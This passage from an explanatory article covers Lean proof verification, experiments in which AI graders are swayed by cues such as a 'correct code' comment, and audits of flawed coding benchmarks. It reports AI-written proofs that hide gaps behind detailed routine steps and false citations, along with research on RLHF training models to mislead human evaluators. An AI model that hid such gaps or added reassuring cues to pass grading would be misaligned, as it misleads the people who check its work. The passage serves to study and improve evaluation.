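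If Lean's rules contradicted one another, every statement would be provable in Lean. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, no consistent system this strong can prove its own consistency, so logicians compare Lean with a system they already trust. Earlier work by Benjamin Werner and Mario Carneiro established that Lean's logic is consistent exactly when standard set theory is, provided set theory is extended with the assumption that infinitely many sets of a certain enormous size exist. *Reflections on Trusting Lean* (Bresolin and Mamino, 2026) proved that Lean and this extended set theory also prove exactly the same statements about whole numbers and sets of whole numbers. A contradiction in Lean's rules would therefore imply a contradiction in a theory that set theorists have studied for decades.

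Lean's kernel is itself a program and can have bugs. According to Lean's *Frequently Asked Questions*, nobody should need to trust Lean's own implementation, because independent programs can check the stored proofs. Joachim Breitner (2026) reports in *Riemann con leche* that the Lean Kernel Arena, a public collection of these checkers, had 36 of them by December 2026.

People disagree about how much a second checker adds. Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, cites a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture (a famous problem about whole numbers) that passed both the official kernel and an independent checker called nanoda. He knows of no case where a second checker caught an error that a proof assistant's own kernel had missed.

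Lean's developers responded to the bugs of 2026 with checkers that come with their own proofs. Leonardo de Moura (2026), in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, describes one, con-leche, which is proved never to accept a contradiction as long as set theory is consistent. This removes programming mistakes in the checker's code. Some circularity remains, since the official kernel checked that proof. A fault in the compiler that built con-leche could also still produce a wrong verdict, so the developers made a version in another language, Rust, whose compiler is unlikely to have the same fault. Every checker also depends on the operating system and the hardware.

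### Comparator

The separate tool that the Lean Language Reference recommends for checking high-risk proofs is called Comparator. The user writes the theorem in a file called the challenge, with `sorry` in place of the proof, and lists the permitted axioms. The other party supplies a solution file with the same theorem and a real proof. If the check succeeds, Lean's *Comparator* page guarantees three things about each listed theorem:

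1. It proves the same statement as the challenge.
2. It uses no axioms beyond the permitted ones.
3. The Lean kernel accepts it.

To establish this, Comparator processes each file in a sandbox, which limits what the code inside can change, and exports the results. It checks that every definition that the challenge's statement depends on is the same in the solution. This check would catch the altered ≤, because the solution's theorem would use a different definition from the challenge's. Comparator then checks the axioms and runs the entire solution through the kernel again.

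The guarantees depend on six stated assumptions. The user must trust everything the challenge file imports, as well as the project's build settings. They must not have compiled the solution beforehand, since hostile code in it could have altered the challenge. Comparator needs two helper programs, one for the sandbox and one for the export. The sandbox must keep the solution from escaping. The kernel must be correct, although if the user switches on nanoda, only one of the two, the kernel or nanoda, has to be correct. The user must not run Comparator from an account with special privileges.

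Comparator guarantees less when the challenge leaves a definition for the solver to fill in, as any request for a program must. If the challenge leaves `sortList` open and asks only for a proof that its output is in order, a function that always returns an empty list passes. The Comparator page gives the mathematical example of a challenge that asks for a statement equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis, where the intended answer is "true" or "false". A solver can submit the Riemann hypothesis itself, since any statement is equivalent to itself.

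The repaired sorting specification still has a loophole. A solver could use `Classical.choice` to define `sortList xs` as "some ordered rearrangement of `xs`". That definition meets both conditions, but it gives no method for finding the rearrangement, so Lean can't compile it into executable code. According to the Comparator page, such open definitions need a further verifier, who may be a person.

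### Buzzard's four questions

In the Xena Project post, Buzzard gives four questions to ask before relying on a claim that a proof "is checked in Lean", especially if an AI model wrote the code. *The Footprint Moved*, on the AI-written website Artificial Wasteland, applies the same questions to the 26 Lean files behind the site's own pages.

1. **Does the Lean statement match the informal statement?** Someone has to compare the two. In October 2026 OpenAI released 290 results with Lean code, and for about 38 of them the code didn't state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had never claimed that it did. At Artificial Wasteland, AI agents compared the pages with the files, and the site corrected thirteen statements that claimed more than the files proved.
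2. **Does the code compile?** Lean must process all of it without errors, preferably in a sandbox. This can take a powerful machine. Buzzard's own computer ran out of memory on Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and Anthropic had to lend him one with 96 processor cores. Two of Artificial Wasteland's files had stopped compiling under the newest version of Lean.
3. **Does the code prove the theorem as stated?** Here the dangers are a hidden `sorry`, an extra axiom or an altered definition, and Comparator checks for all three. Eight of Artificial Wasteland's theorems turned out to depend on `Classical.choice` under the newest version, although the pages stated that they didn't. Lean had begun to use a different library proof for a routine step, which left the meaning of the theorems unchanged.
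4. **Does the code exploit a bug in Lean's official kernel?** Running other checkers makes this less likely. Breitner had not seen any AI agent try to exploit such a bug unless someone had asked it to.

Six kernels accepted all 26 of Artificial Wasteland's files, but they did not check the thirteen overstated claims because they never received the English sentences.

### How much is left to read

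Software can do most of the work of answering the last three questions, so people mainly have to answer the first. Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem runs to 13 million lines, but the theorem's statement takes only a few, which involve nothing more advanced than whole numbers, addition and powers. A reader who understands those lines and trusts the checks doesn't have to read the proof.

Statements about more advanced objects take much longer to read. Mathlib, the main library of Lean mathematics, contains over 100,000 definitions that human experts have checked, but many subjects need definitions it lacks. Buzzard describes a Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, that relies on over 10,000 lines of code beyond Mathlib, even without a proof.

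Another of his examples is the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups. An AI system built by the company Axiom proved a Lean version of it. The file containing the statement imports over 250,000 lines from an AI-written library, about 5,600 of which contain the definitions that matter. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the exceptional cases in the list.

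He considers the proof itself by far the strongest evidence that this statement is right, because a wrong definition would probably make the classification false, and then no proof could exist. This reasoning works for mistakes like the one in the Fermat example. But a definition that weakened the theorem could leave it provable, just as the empty list satisfies a specification that mentions only order. Somebody has to read the 5,600 lines to rule that out.

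## Experiments on graders swayed by presentation

An author's reassuring comments can't affect whether Lean's kernel accepts a proof or whether code passes a unit test. How much this matters depends on how easily presentation sways the people and AI models who would otherwise do the grading. AI graders are well suited to experiments on this question because they can read thousands of answers and don't remember earlier versions of the same answer.

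### Six cues in right and wrong programs

For *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, researchers at Seoul National University and LG AI Research collected 2,000 programs that people had submitted to beginners' programming contests, in five languages. Half were correct. The other half ran normally but gave wrong answers. The researchers removed every comment, then made altered copies that each carried one cue. None of the cues changes what a program does:

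- a comment reading "correct code"
- a comment implying that an expert wrote the program
- a comment implying that a beginner did, such as "I'm new to coding"
- two or three comments that describe the program's task wrongly
- random strings of 24 letters in place of the variable names
- an extra function that the program never uses

Six AI graders read the task description and one program at a time, reasoned step by step, and judged the program correct or incorrect. They had no tests or reference solution. The table shows the results for four of them on the Python programs.

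| Grader | Wrong programs accepted, no cue | Wrong programs accepted, "correct code" comment | Correct programs rejected, no cue | Correct programs rejected, task described wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 36.9% | 49.0% | 15.3% | 39.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 36.5% | 48.2% | 20.3% | 31.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 19.3% | 34.7% | 35.8% | 51.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 16.5% | 41.9% | 51.0% | 75.5% |

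Two words in a comment made Llama more likely to accept any program, right or wrong. Its false accepts more than doubled, while the share of correct programs it accepted rose from 49.0% to 83.3%. Its average accuracy on right and wrong programs therefore rose from about 66% to 71%, which would have hidden the increase in false accepts from anyone tracking only overall accuracy.

Among the cues that made graders harsher, wrong task descriptions had the largest effect, shifting accuracy by 15.3 percentage points on average across all graders and languages. They are also the least cosmetic cue, since a comment about a different task is some evidence that the author misread the request and might make a careful person suspicious too. The beginner's comment shifted accuracy by 5.6 points, random names by 4.3 and the unused function by 3.1. Comments implying an expert author had a weaker and less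 consistent effect. Bigger models were no less susceptible, as the wrong task descriptions shifted GPT-4o's accuracy by 20.8 points and the smaller GPT-4o-mini's by 16.1.

Random names make code harder for people to follow, but Gemini 2.0 Flash approved programs more often when random names of two or more letters replaced the sensible ones the programmers had chosen, and its approval rose further as the names grew to 48 letters. Adding one unused function had no consistent effect, but adding eight raised the share of wrong Python programs that Gemini accepted from 36.5% to 53.4%. The eight functions also made the programs more than five times as long, so the experiment can't separate the effect of apparent sophistication from the effect of length.

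The researchers also tried a remedy, again with Gemini on the Python programs. They told the grader to write test cases and judge each program against them. Wrong task descriptions then lowered acceptance of correct programs by 3.3 points instead of 10.8. The remedy helped less with the "correct code" comment, which still raised acceptance of wrong programs by 6.7 points, compared with 11.7 before. Average accuracy without any cue fell from 71.6% to 66.8%. Only the prompt had changed, so the grader had to imagine what each program would do on the tests, and comments could still sway it. Comments would not affect the results if the tests were actually run.

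### Notes beside unchanged code

Zhao and colleagues changed the grader's instructions rather than the code. They used 5,352 pairs of answers to programming tasks, each with one right and one wrong answer according to tests or a known correct output, and the grader had to pick the better one. In most conditions the instructions also contained a short note about each answer, for example that the one shown first "communicates in a confident, constructive tone" and the other in a hesitant one. Each note always described the answer in the same position, while the researchers ran every pair in both orders.

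The next table gives the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, a small open model specialized in code, at choosing between two programs.

| Note about the answer shown first | Accuracy when that answer is correct | Accuracy when the other is correct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61.0% | 44.3% |
| Confident tone (the other hesitant) | 92.6% | 8.4% |
| Refined revision (the other a draft) | 86.9% | 16.8% |
| Follows an expert handbook (the other doesn't) | 78.1% | 23.9% |
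| Long and detailed (the other concise) | 30.4% | 72.1% |

With the note about tone, the grader chose the answer shown first about 92% of the time, whether or not it was correct. The note about length made the grader less likely to choose that answer, although Gemini had favored programs lengthened with unused functions. Common sense therefore doesn't reliably predict which cues will help an answer.

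Without any note, this grader was right 53% of the time on average, barely better than chance, so it had little real judgment for a cue to override. Another open model, Qwen3-4B, gave a usable verdict on only 44% of the pairs. The strongest grader, an OpenAI GPT model, was right about 80% of the time without notes. To save money, Zhao and colleagues reported its results only with the correct answer shown first, which makes some of them hard to interpret. When a note called the correct answer a refined revision, accuracy on program repairs rose from 82.9% to 92.5%, but a grader that simply followed the note would also score higher.

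Two notes meant to flatter the correct answer made the GPT grader less likely to choose it. When the grader had to choose the correct one of two unit tests, its accuracy fell from 77.5% to 61.0% after a note that the first answer, which was correct, had "rich formatting and engaging trivia". It fell to 62.5% when the note credited that answer to AlphaCode2, a well-known programming model.

A common way to test a grader is to run it twice and see whether its verdicts match. On the unit-test pairs, the formatting note raised the GPT grader's self-agreement from 69.9% to 81.6%, while its accuracy fell. A cue that pushes every verdict in the same direction makes a grader look reliable on this test.

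Zhao and colleagues recommend showing each pair of answers in both orders and keeping the grader's instructions strictly neutral. Showing both orders exposes a preference for one position but does nothing about a preference for a confident tone, because an answer usually keeps its tone when its position changes. Neutral instructions also don't change what is written in the answer itself.

### Proofs in ordinary language

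A grader who doubts a piece of code can run it, but a proof written in ordinary mathematical prose must be translated into a formal language before a proof checker can verify it, so the usual standard is an expert's reading. In *QEDBENCH*, Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues (2026) measured how closely AI graders come to that standard. Five AI models wrote more than 1,300 proofs for 272 problems at the level of advanced undergraduate and early graduate courses. Forty-eight experts spent over 1,000 hours scoring the proofs from 0 to 1, with two experts on each proof where possible and a third to settle disagreements. A score of 0.9 or more counted as a pass. Seven AI graders then scored the same proofs.

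The experts passed 67.7% of the proofs. Llama 4 Maverick, an open model from Meta, passed 90.2%, including 74.8% of the proofs that the experts failed. GPT-5.2 Pro, which matched the experts best overall, accepted 38.0% of the proofs they failed. These figures imply that about one in six of the proofs GPT-5.2 Pro passed was flawed, as were more than one in four of those Llama passed.

A grader can match the experts' overall pass rate and still grade poorly. DeepSeek-V3 came closest to that rate, passing 72.2% of the proofs, but it accepted 39.6% of the flawed ones and rejected 12.3% of the sound ones. The two kinds of error largely cancelled out in the total.

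The grading errors also depended on the subject. In combinatorics, where a proof often has to construct some new object, Llama's average score was 0.36 above the experts'. In complex analysis, where experts let standard steps go unexplained, DeepSeek-V3's was 0.14 below. In one flawed proof about arbitrary graphs, the proof's author assumed that the graph was finite so that the induction would end. Nothing on the page looks wrong, so a grader can catch this error only by remembering that the problem also allowed infinite graphs.

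Gonzalez and colleagues also tested whether graders gave higher scores to proofs dense with commands and symbols from LaTeX, the typesetting system mathematicians use. Such proofs look rigorous whether or not their logic holds. Scores rose with LaTeX density for Qwen 2.5 Max (correlation 0.169) and Llama (0.157), but GPT-5.2 Pro's correlation of −0.036 was indistinguishable from zero. The two positive correlations each account for under 3% of the variation in scores, so typesetting can't explain most of Llama's leniency.

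No one rewrote a proof with more or fewer symbols and graded it again, as the code experiments did with comments, so the weaker graders may have favoured dense proofs because better proofs contain more formulas. GPT-5.2 Pro's result is some evidence against that explanation, since a grader that agrees fairly well with the experts should also have favoured dense proofs if they were better. Most likely, dense notation slightly raises a flawed proof's chance of passing the weaker graders.

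### Instructions that did not fix the graders

Gonzalez and colleagues tried several changes to the grading procedure. They first suspected that the instructions were too vague, so they wrote a stricter marking guide for each problem, with penalties for using advanced theorems without deriving them. GPT-5.2 Pro's correlation with the experts fell from 0.69 to 0.67, and Llama still accepted 72.1% of flawed proofs, down from 74.8%. They conclude that a model's own standard for a good proof overrides the instructions.

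The lower correlation is weak evidence of whether the graders followed the strict guide, because the experts had scored the proofs with the more permissive one. A grader that followed the strict guide would have agreed with the experts less. Llama's result is better evidence, because a grader that applied the new penalties should have rejected many more proofs.

The pattern of leniency persisted when graders gave a plain pass or fail instead of a score on a six-step scale, and when randomness was removed from their output. In the main runs, the graders had to state a score before giving any reasons, which might have handicapped them. But in other runs, where they could also write a critique, they often described a serious flaw and then passed the proof anyway, so part of the problem is that they don't always count the errors they notice against the proof.

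The researchers decided against having Lean check the proofs, partly because a model might formally prove a theorem that is weaker than the one in the problem or different from it.

### Errors planted in good proofs

The code experiments held correctness fixed and varied the appearance. *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (Ospanov, Feng and colleagues, 2026) did nearly the reverse, inserting subtle errors into correct solutions to the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad. Each error, such as a lemma applied without justification, was designed to lower the score by a certain number of points out of seven. In the resulting 48 solutions, most of the argument around the errors was sound and well written.

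Two experts graded the solutions. Ospanov and colleagues measured agreement with quadratic weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, and which counts large disagreements far more heavily than small ones. The experts' kappa was 0.76, and their grades were within one point of each other on 85% of the solutions.

Fourteen AI models then graded the same solutions. Even when given a reference solution and the official marking scheme, all scored below 0.70. When given only the problem and the candidate's solution, the best scored 0.53. Graders usually have no reference solution in everyday use, so 0.53 is the more realistic figure. Some smaller models did better without the extra material, because they couldn't follow the reference solution and invented claims about it.

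Most of the errors that Ospanov and colleagues detail gave too much credit. When each model's grade was the most common of its 16 attempts, Kimi-K2.5 awarded on average 2.2 points too many out of seven and Gemini 3 Pro 1.4 too many, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash awarded 0.6 too few. Repeating the grading and taking a vote helped only slightly. The researchers did better by having a model argue for each possible grade in turn and then judge which argument was fairest, with more attempts on close cases. This raised Gemini's agreement with the experts from 0.45 to 0.63, but DeepSeek's, at 0.66, was about the same as with its best vote. The method also needs a reference solution, so it can't grade a proof of a new result.

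The study shows how graders perform when the writing around an error contains no sign of it. It can't show that polish caused them to miss the errors, because it didn't vary how the solutions looked and a sample of 48 is small.

### What the First Proof referees noticed

In the First Proof project, mathematicians give AI systems research problems that people have solved but not yet published. For the June 2026 round, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *First Proof Second Batch*, tested four systems on ten problems and had about 30 specialists referee the 39 solutions. The organizers replaced the systems' names with animal names, such as Ocelot, so the referees didn't know which system had written each solution. At least two referees read each one.

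The organizers took unusual care to separate correctness from the quality of the writing. They asked referees to give most weight to correctness, and told them that a comprehensible, correct solution should never rank below "minor revisions", however bad its exposition. A gap counted as minor only if the referee judged that a competent mathematician could fix it so reliably that nobody would need to check the repair.

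A recurring complaint in the reports was that the AI solutions often worked through the routine parts in meticulous detail and hurried past the hardest step, sometimes saying that it followed from "standard arguments" or citing a paper that didn't contain the result. Whether or not anything in the systems' training aimed at this, it hides the gap well. Readers come to trust the solution because of careful work on steps that anyone in the field could have filled in, and then meet the gap where it is hardest to fill. A citation makes the gap even harder to notice, since a busy reader will usually trust it.

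A proof assistant would stop at that step until the author supplied the argument or marked the gap with `sorry`, however detailed the rest of the file was.

These reports are expert observations, not a controlled experiment. They include only the gaps that referees caught, and a solution whose gap fooled every referee would appear as correct, so the reports don't show how often referees miss convincing errors.

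The systems' scores quickly went out of date. In June the best system solved six or seven of the ten problems, according to *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* (Howlett, 2026). By October a system called ProofCouncil had solved nine of ten new problems (First Proof, 2026). That round also penalized wrong answers to encourage systems to submit nothing when they had no proof.

In First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026), referees scored correctness, exposition and attribution separately. The best system, ProofCouncil, received negative average marks for exposition on a third of its answers. Its good mathematics was often badly written, so a grader who relied on polish would now risk rejecting correct proofs as well as accepting wrong ones.

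### Training on human approval

If presentation sways graders, a model that learns from their verdicts might learn to be persuasive instead of right. Wen and colleagues (2024) reported this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained models on human approval with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) and asked people to judge the models' answers before and after. People misjudged the answers more often after the training. On programming tasks, people could write their own tests, and some wrong programs passed every test they wrote.

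In 2026, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll traced much of the 2024 result to bugs and did not reproduce it in a corrected run. Such training may still make models more misleading, but the 2024 experiment alone is no longer enough evidence that it does.

The programs that passed the evaluators' own tests suggest a danger that doesn't depend on the training effect. A plausible program can influence which inputs evaluators choose to test, as the faulty sorting function's description could.

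### How often a cue would matter in practice

The number of extra mistakes a presentation effect would cause in a team's own work depends on the share of wrong answers the team starts with, as well as on the size of the effect in an experiment. With no cue, GPT-4o accepted 84.7% of the correct Python programs and 36.9% of the wrong ones. The next table shows what share of the programs it accepts would be wrong, depending on how many were wrong to begin with.

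| Wrong programs among those submitted | Wrong among those accepted, no cue | Wrong among those accepted, all carrying the "correct code" comment |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 30% | 35% |
| 10% | 4.6% | 5.6% |

The flattering comment added only modestly to GPT-4o's already large number of errors. Most of its false accepts occurred even with all comments removed from the code. A good test suite would catch many of these ordinary misreadings as well as the errors caused by flattery, and for GPT-4o most of the benefit would come from catching the misreadings. For Llama 3.1 70B, however, the comment raised false accepts from 16.5% to 41.9%, so it caused most of the false accepts that occurred when it was present.

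Both calculations assume that right and wrong programs carry the comment equally often. The researchers added the cues themselves, so their results don't show how common such comments are in real submissions, or whether they appear more often in wrong answers. A model that had learned to add reassuring comments mainly when it was unsure would do more damage than the table suggests. With GPT-4o, if half the programs were wrong and only those carried the comment, 37% of the accepted programs would be wrong.

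The programs were also short answers to contest problems, each with a complete description of the task. Graders of ordinary software deal with longer code and vaguer requests, which leave more room for presentation to sway them. But they can also spend longer, ask the author questions, and run the program, none of which the AI graders in the code experiments did. The named models among those AI graders date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may be less swayed by the same cues.

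The most direct measurement would give one grader the same answers, with the same planted cues, once with test results and once without. If the cues lost their effect when the grader could see the results, a team could keep its graders and show them the results. If a confident comment still led the grader to pass an answer that had failed a test, the test alone would have to decide the verdict. Neither Zhao and colleagues nor the researchers who planted the six cues made that comparison.

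## Audits of test suites that accept wrong answers or reject right ones

If a test alone determines whether answers are correct, any mistake in it affects every answer it is used to check. Researchers have looked for such mistakes in test suites used as the standard of correctness, including benchmarks that companies use to compare their models. In most of these audits, they add tests or loosen ones they consider unfair, then rerun programs that the original suite had already passed or failed. In others, engineers or AI models read each test alongside its task.

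### More tests for the same programs

For AI-written code, the method goes back to *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (Liu, Xia and colleagues, 2023). The paper examined HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python problems, each with a reference solution and an average of 9.6 tests. Its tool, EvalPlus, first had ChatGPT read the reference solution and propose about 30 awkward inputs per problem. EvalPlus then made small changes to these inputs, such as adding 1 to a number or repeating an item in a list, to make about a thousand more. A candidate program failed if its output differed from the reference solution's on any input. The average problem ended up with 764 tests.

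GPT-4's pass rate fell from 88.4% on the original suite to 76.2% on the larger one, so about one in seven of the programs that had passed the original tests failed the new ones. Rankings also changed. Phind-CodeLlama, an open model, trailed ChatGPT 71.3% to 73.2% on the original suite but led it 67.1% to 63.4% on the larger one.

One of the wrong programs, written by ChatGPT, resembles the faulty sorting function. It was supposed to return the values that two lists share, sorted and without repeats. It sorted them correctly but then converted the result to a set, which doesn't preserve order. Python lists very small whole numbers in a set in ascending order, so the program passed the original tests, whose expected answers were lists such as [2, 3, 4]. When both lists are [6, 8, 1], it puts the 8 first instead of last.

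Liu and colleagues also searched for a small subset of their tests that would still catch nearly all the wrong programs. GPT-4's pass rate was 78.0% with about 16 tests per problem, close to its rate with 764. Most of the gain therefore came from choosing better inputs rather than running more of them.

The audit also found 18 defects in HumanEval's own reference solutions, affecting 11% of the problems. One solution, meant to check whether a date is valid, rejected the 31st of every month because of a missing pair of brackets, and none of the original tests exposed this. Liu and colleagues wrote new reference solutions because comparing candidates with a faulty one would fail correct programs. For 83 problems, they also had to decide which conditions a legal input must meet and write them down, because a program can't fairly fail on an input that the problem rules out.

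### Accepted repairs of real software

Hidden tests in SWE-bench come from the change that fixed each bug, and the project's programmers wrote most of them to confirm that one repair. In 2024 OpenAI tried to remove unfair tasks by having three engineers independently review each of 1,699 tasks. The 500 that passed became SWE-bench Verified.

*UTBoost* (2025) nevertheless found 26 tasks in that set whose tests were too weak. It also describes errors in the software that reads the test results. Correcting that software alone changed 79 recorded verdicts on SWE-bench Verified, according to *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a review of such audits.

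In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) wrote new tests for code that the existing tests didn't exercise, then generated plausible but wrong repairs and added tests to catch those. They strengthened the tests for half the tasks and reran 11,041 accepted repairs from the 30 highest-scoring agents. The new tests rejected 2,184 of them, or 20%. The leading agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which put it in fifth place.

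Added tests can be unfair. Wu and colleagues report that Yu's team inspected all 500 tasks before the main experiment, found that 53 had new tests tied to details of the reference repair, and revised or removed those tests. Wu and colleagues also describe PatchDiff, a study that compared 877 accepted repairs with the reference repairs on generated inputs and found that 260 behaved differently. Its researchers examined 77 of the 260 by hand and judged 22 wrong and 4 correct. They couldn't settle the other 51, usually because the bug report didn't make clear what the program should do.

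In *TESTJACK*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to build that ruling into an automatic procedure. One AI agent lists the requirements in the task description and writes a test for each one it suspects the repair violates. The test must pass on the reference repair and fail on the repair under examination. A second agent then decides, from the description alone, whether the task requires what the test checks. By this standard, 1,545 of 4,487 accepted repairs (34.4%) were wrong.

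The rate was 7.6% on SWE-bench Verified, 29.2% on the newer SWE-Bench Pro, and 43.5% on DeepSWE, whose developers wrote their tests from scratch to avoid the weaknesses of inherited ones. One likely reason for DeepSWE's higher rate is that its tasks are larger, so a fixed suite has more behaviour to cover.

Yao's 7.6% and Yu's 20% concern the same benchmark, but the repairs and the rules for judging them differed. Yao and colleagues examined 805 repairs by one recent model, while Yu and colleagues examined submissions from 30 agents. Yu's tests took their expected results from the reference repair, so some may still have penalized repairs that differed from it in reasonable ways.

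### Contest programs that official tests accepted

Programming contests are a better setting for seeing how well careful test writers can do, because the problem statement settles which outputs are correct. Xie, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents as Test-Suite Auditors*, audited the official tests of AtCoder, a Japanese contest site. They gave coding agents each problem's statement and one accepted solution, and asked for inputs likely to break faulty programs. The agents saw neither the official tests nor the programs being checked. The researchers then ran the inputs on 20,375 accepted programs for 106 problems.

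Inputs from one agent, OpenAI's Codex, made 729 of these programs repeatedly give a different result from the one on which eight accepted solutions agreed. The researchers then ran a sample of 80 accepted solutions for each disputed problem and withdrew 125 flags because the majority gave the same result as the flagged program. All but two of those flags concerned a single problem. The researchers withdrew another 15 that came from harmless rounding differences, which left 589 faulty programs, or 2.9% of those examined.

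Four other agents raised the total to 906. The researchers discarded 1,094 more programs because every input that broke them violated the limits in the problem statement. Without that filter, more than half of the programs reported as wrong would have been flagged because of invalid inputs. Reviewers checked a sample of 203 findings by hand and overturned none.

Even so, the official suites caught slightly more of the faulty programs that AtCoder had originally rejected, with 93.6% on a rerun against 91.9% to 93.2% for the five agents' suites. The same number of random inputs caught about 11 percentage points fewer than the official suites.

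*Beyond the Verdict* (2026) gives an example of a fault that experts' tests can miss. A program that earned full marks in a USA Computing Olympiad contest solved a problem about cows playing a hand game, then ran a pointless loop. The number of steps in the loop was the square of the number of cows in the largest group with identical strategies. An AI judge wrote a test in which all 200,000 cows had the same strategy, so the loop needed 40 billion steps and the program ran out of time.

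### Tasks that reject correct repairs

When a wrong program passes a test suite, one input on which it fails is enough to expose it. A failed test is harder to interpret, because the program may be wrong or the test may be unfair.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked every problem they raised. Of the 138 tasks, 59.4% had serious flaws in their tests or descriptions. The tests required particular implementation details in 35.5% of the tasks and checked for functions that the description never mentioned in 18.8%. Another 5.1% had other flaws.

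In one task, a user of the pylint code checker wanted its diagrams to show the declared types of variables. The hidden tests import a function named `get_annotation`, a name the project's programmers invented for their own fix, so any solution that uses another name fails before its results are checked. Another task comes from a change to the sympy mathematics library that fixed three bugs. The tests cover all three, although the task description mentions only one.

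The 59.4% figure doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI audited tasks that a strong model often failed, and unfair tests are one reason for failing. Even if every other task is sound, the roughly 82 flawed tasks make up 16% of the full 500.

Unfair tests also reward models for remembering information missing from the task description. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 model solved 31 tasks that the company judged almost impossible to solve from their descriptions. In one, which involved the web framework Django, the tests required a setting called `edit_only` that the description didn't specify. In its written reasoning, the model recalled the setting from Django's release notes. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark with longer descriptions written by people.

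### The audit of SWE-Bench Pro

Five months later OpenAI withdrew that recommendation. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an audit of the 731 public tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, on which the best pass rate had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. An automated filter used the task descriptions, the tests and models' attempts to flag 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents investigated each flagged task and a researcher made the final decision, marking 200 as broken (27.4% of the benchmark). Separately, five engineers reviewed each flagged task, and their review marked 249 as broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken.

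It sorted the defects into four types:

- Overly strict tests demand implementation details that the description doesn't specify.
- Underspecified prompts leave out requirements that the hidden tests check and that a solver couldn't reasonably infer.
- Low-coverage tests check only part of the requested feature.
- Misleading prompts point towards the wrong behaviour or contradict the tests.

Low coverage lets incomplete answers pass. The other defects mostly make good answers fail.

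The two reviews differed most over low coverage, which was the main defect in 4.1% of all tasks (about 30) according to the agents and 9.4% (about 69) according to the engineers. This difference accounts for most of the 49 extra tasks that the engineers marked as broken. OpenAI attributes it to cautious labelling by the agents and to the engineers' readiness to find several defects in one task. Low coverage may also have been harder for the agents to detect, because a missing test produces no failed attempts to investigate, as an unfair test does, and a reviewer has to imagine an incomplete solution that would pass. For the same reason, 9.4% is probably too low, since neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had let through.

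### What SWE-Bench Pro V2 repaired and discarded

Researchers at Scale AI and Reflection AI then revised the benchmark, repairing 391 of the 731 tasks and discarding 89, which left 642 (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026, *SWE-Bench Pro V2*). The table counts each changed task once, under its main defect.

| Defect | Repaired | Discarded |
|---|---|---|
| Tests require something the description never states | 119 | 22 |
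| Description contradicts the tests | 10 | 5 |
| Description gives away part of the solution or tests | 18 | 4 |
| Tests miss part of the change or check incidental details | 1 | 33 |
| Grading software or environment decides the result | 228 | 19 |
| Other | 15 | 6 |

These 480 tasks are 66% of the benchmark, more than twice OpenAI's estimate, but about half of them had faults in the grading system. For example, the old grading software couldn't install the hidden tests if a solver had edited the same data file, which caused two models to lose 44 attempts. The first four rows cover defects in descriptions and tests, which affected 212 tasks, or 29% of the benchmark. That is close to OpenAI's figure, though the two teams used different criteria.

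Dan and colleagues usually repaired the task description and left the tests alone, because a looser test would change what the benchmark measures. One task asked for a scan of the applications on a Mac. When an application's name was unreadable, the hidden test expected "Sample", while a solver who followed the description would report "Sample.app". No system had solved the original task, but all five systems that the researchers compared solved it once the description said to remove the ".app" ending.

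When a test covered too little, the engineers almost always discarded the task instead of writing a better test. In one discarded task, the tests for a new data cache covered only its error handling, so a cache that never stored anything would have passed.

On the revised set, the best system solved 99.4% of the tasks, and at least one of the strongest systems solved each task. This is good evidence that the tasks are now solvable, but much weaker evidence that the tests catch wrong solutions. The researchers confirmed that submitting no change fails every task, and they blocked several ways of cheating, but a plausible wrong repair is far harder to reject than an empty one.

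### Errors that cancel in the average

Siddeeq, Waseem and colleagues (2026), in *CodeAssay*, measured both kinds of error on the same answers. They wrote a benchmark of Python tasks, and a colleague who hadn't written the tasks tried to break every reference solution and test suite. In the first 138 tasks, the colleague found 59 whose tests passed a program known to be wrong and 28 whose tests required something the task didn't state. After repairs, the team regraded 1,890 stored verdicts on 135 tasks, and 170 changed, 83 from pass to fail and 87 from fail to pass.

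The overall pass rate rose only from 91.0% to 91.2%, but the gap between the best and worst models doubled, from 11.9 to 23.7 percentage points. Some of the 87 programs that went from fail to pass may have failed the old tests only because the models had written them from the repaired descriptions.

Separate teams have studied the two errors on SWE-bench Verified. In *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, Aggarwal and Hu (2026) had two AI models read each task's description and tests and judge whether some reasonable, correct repair would fail. They flagged a task as unfair only if both models agreed that one would. On 206 tasks already known to be fair or unfair, the method caught 89% of the unfair tasks and wrongly flagged 4% of the fair ones. It flagged 23% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified and 35% of those in SWE-Bench Pro. In one flagged task, a date selector crashed when someone entered an enormous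 year, and the hidden test required the repaired version to return exactly "0-0-0", although the bug report never mentions what it should return.

Aggarwal and Hu then had a model loosen the tests of 108 flagged tasks and reran 2,186 repairs that had failed only the tests for the reported bug. This time, 61% passed. Loosening a fair test also lets wrong repairs through, so they ran a control on tasks that neither model had flagged. There, 29% of failed repairs passed after forced loosening, and most of those in a sample they read fixed only part of the bug.

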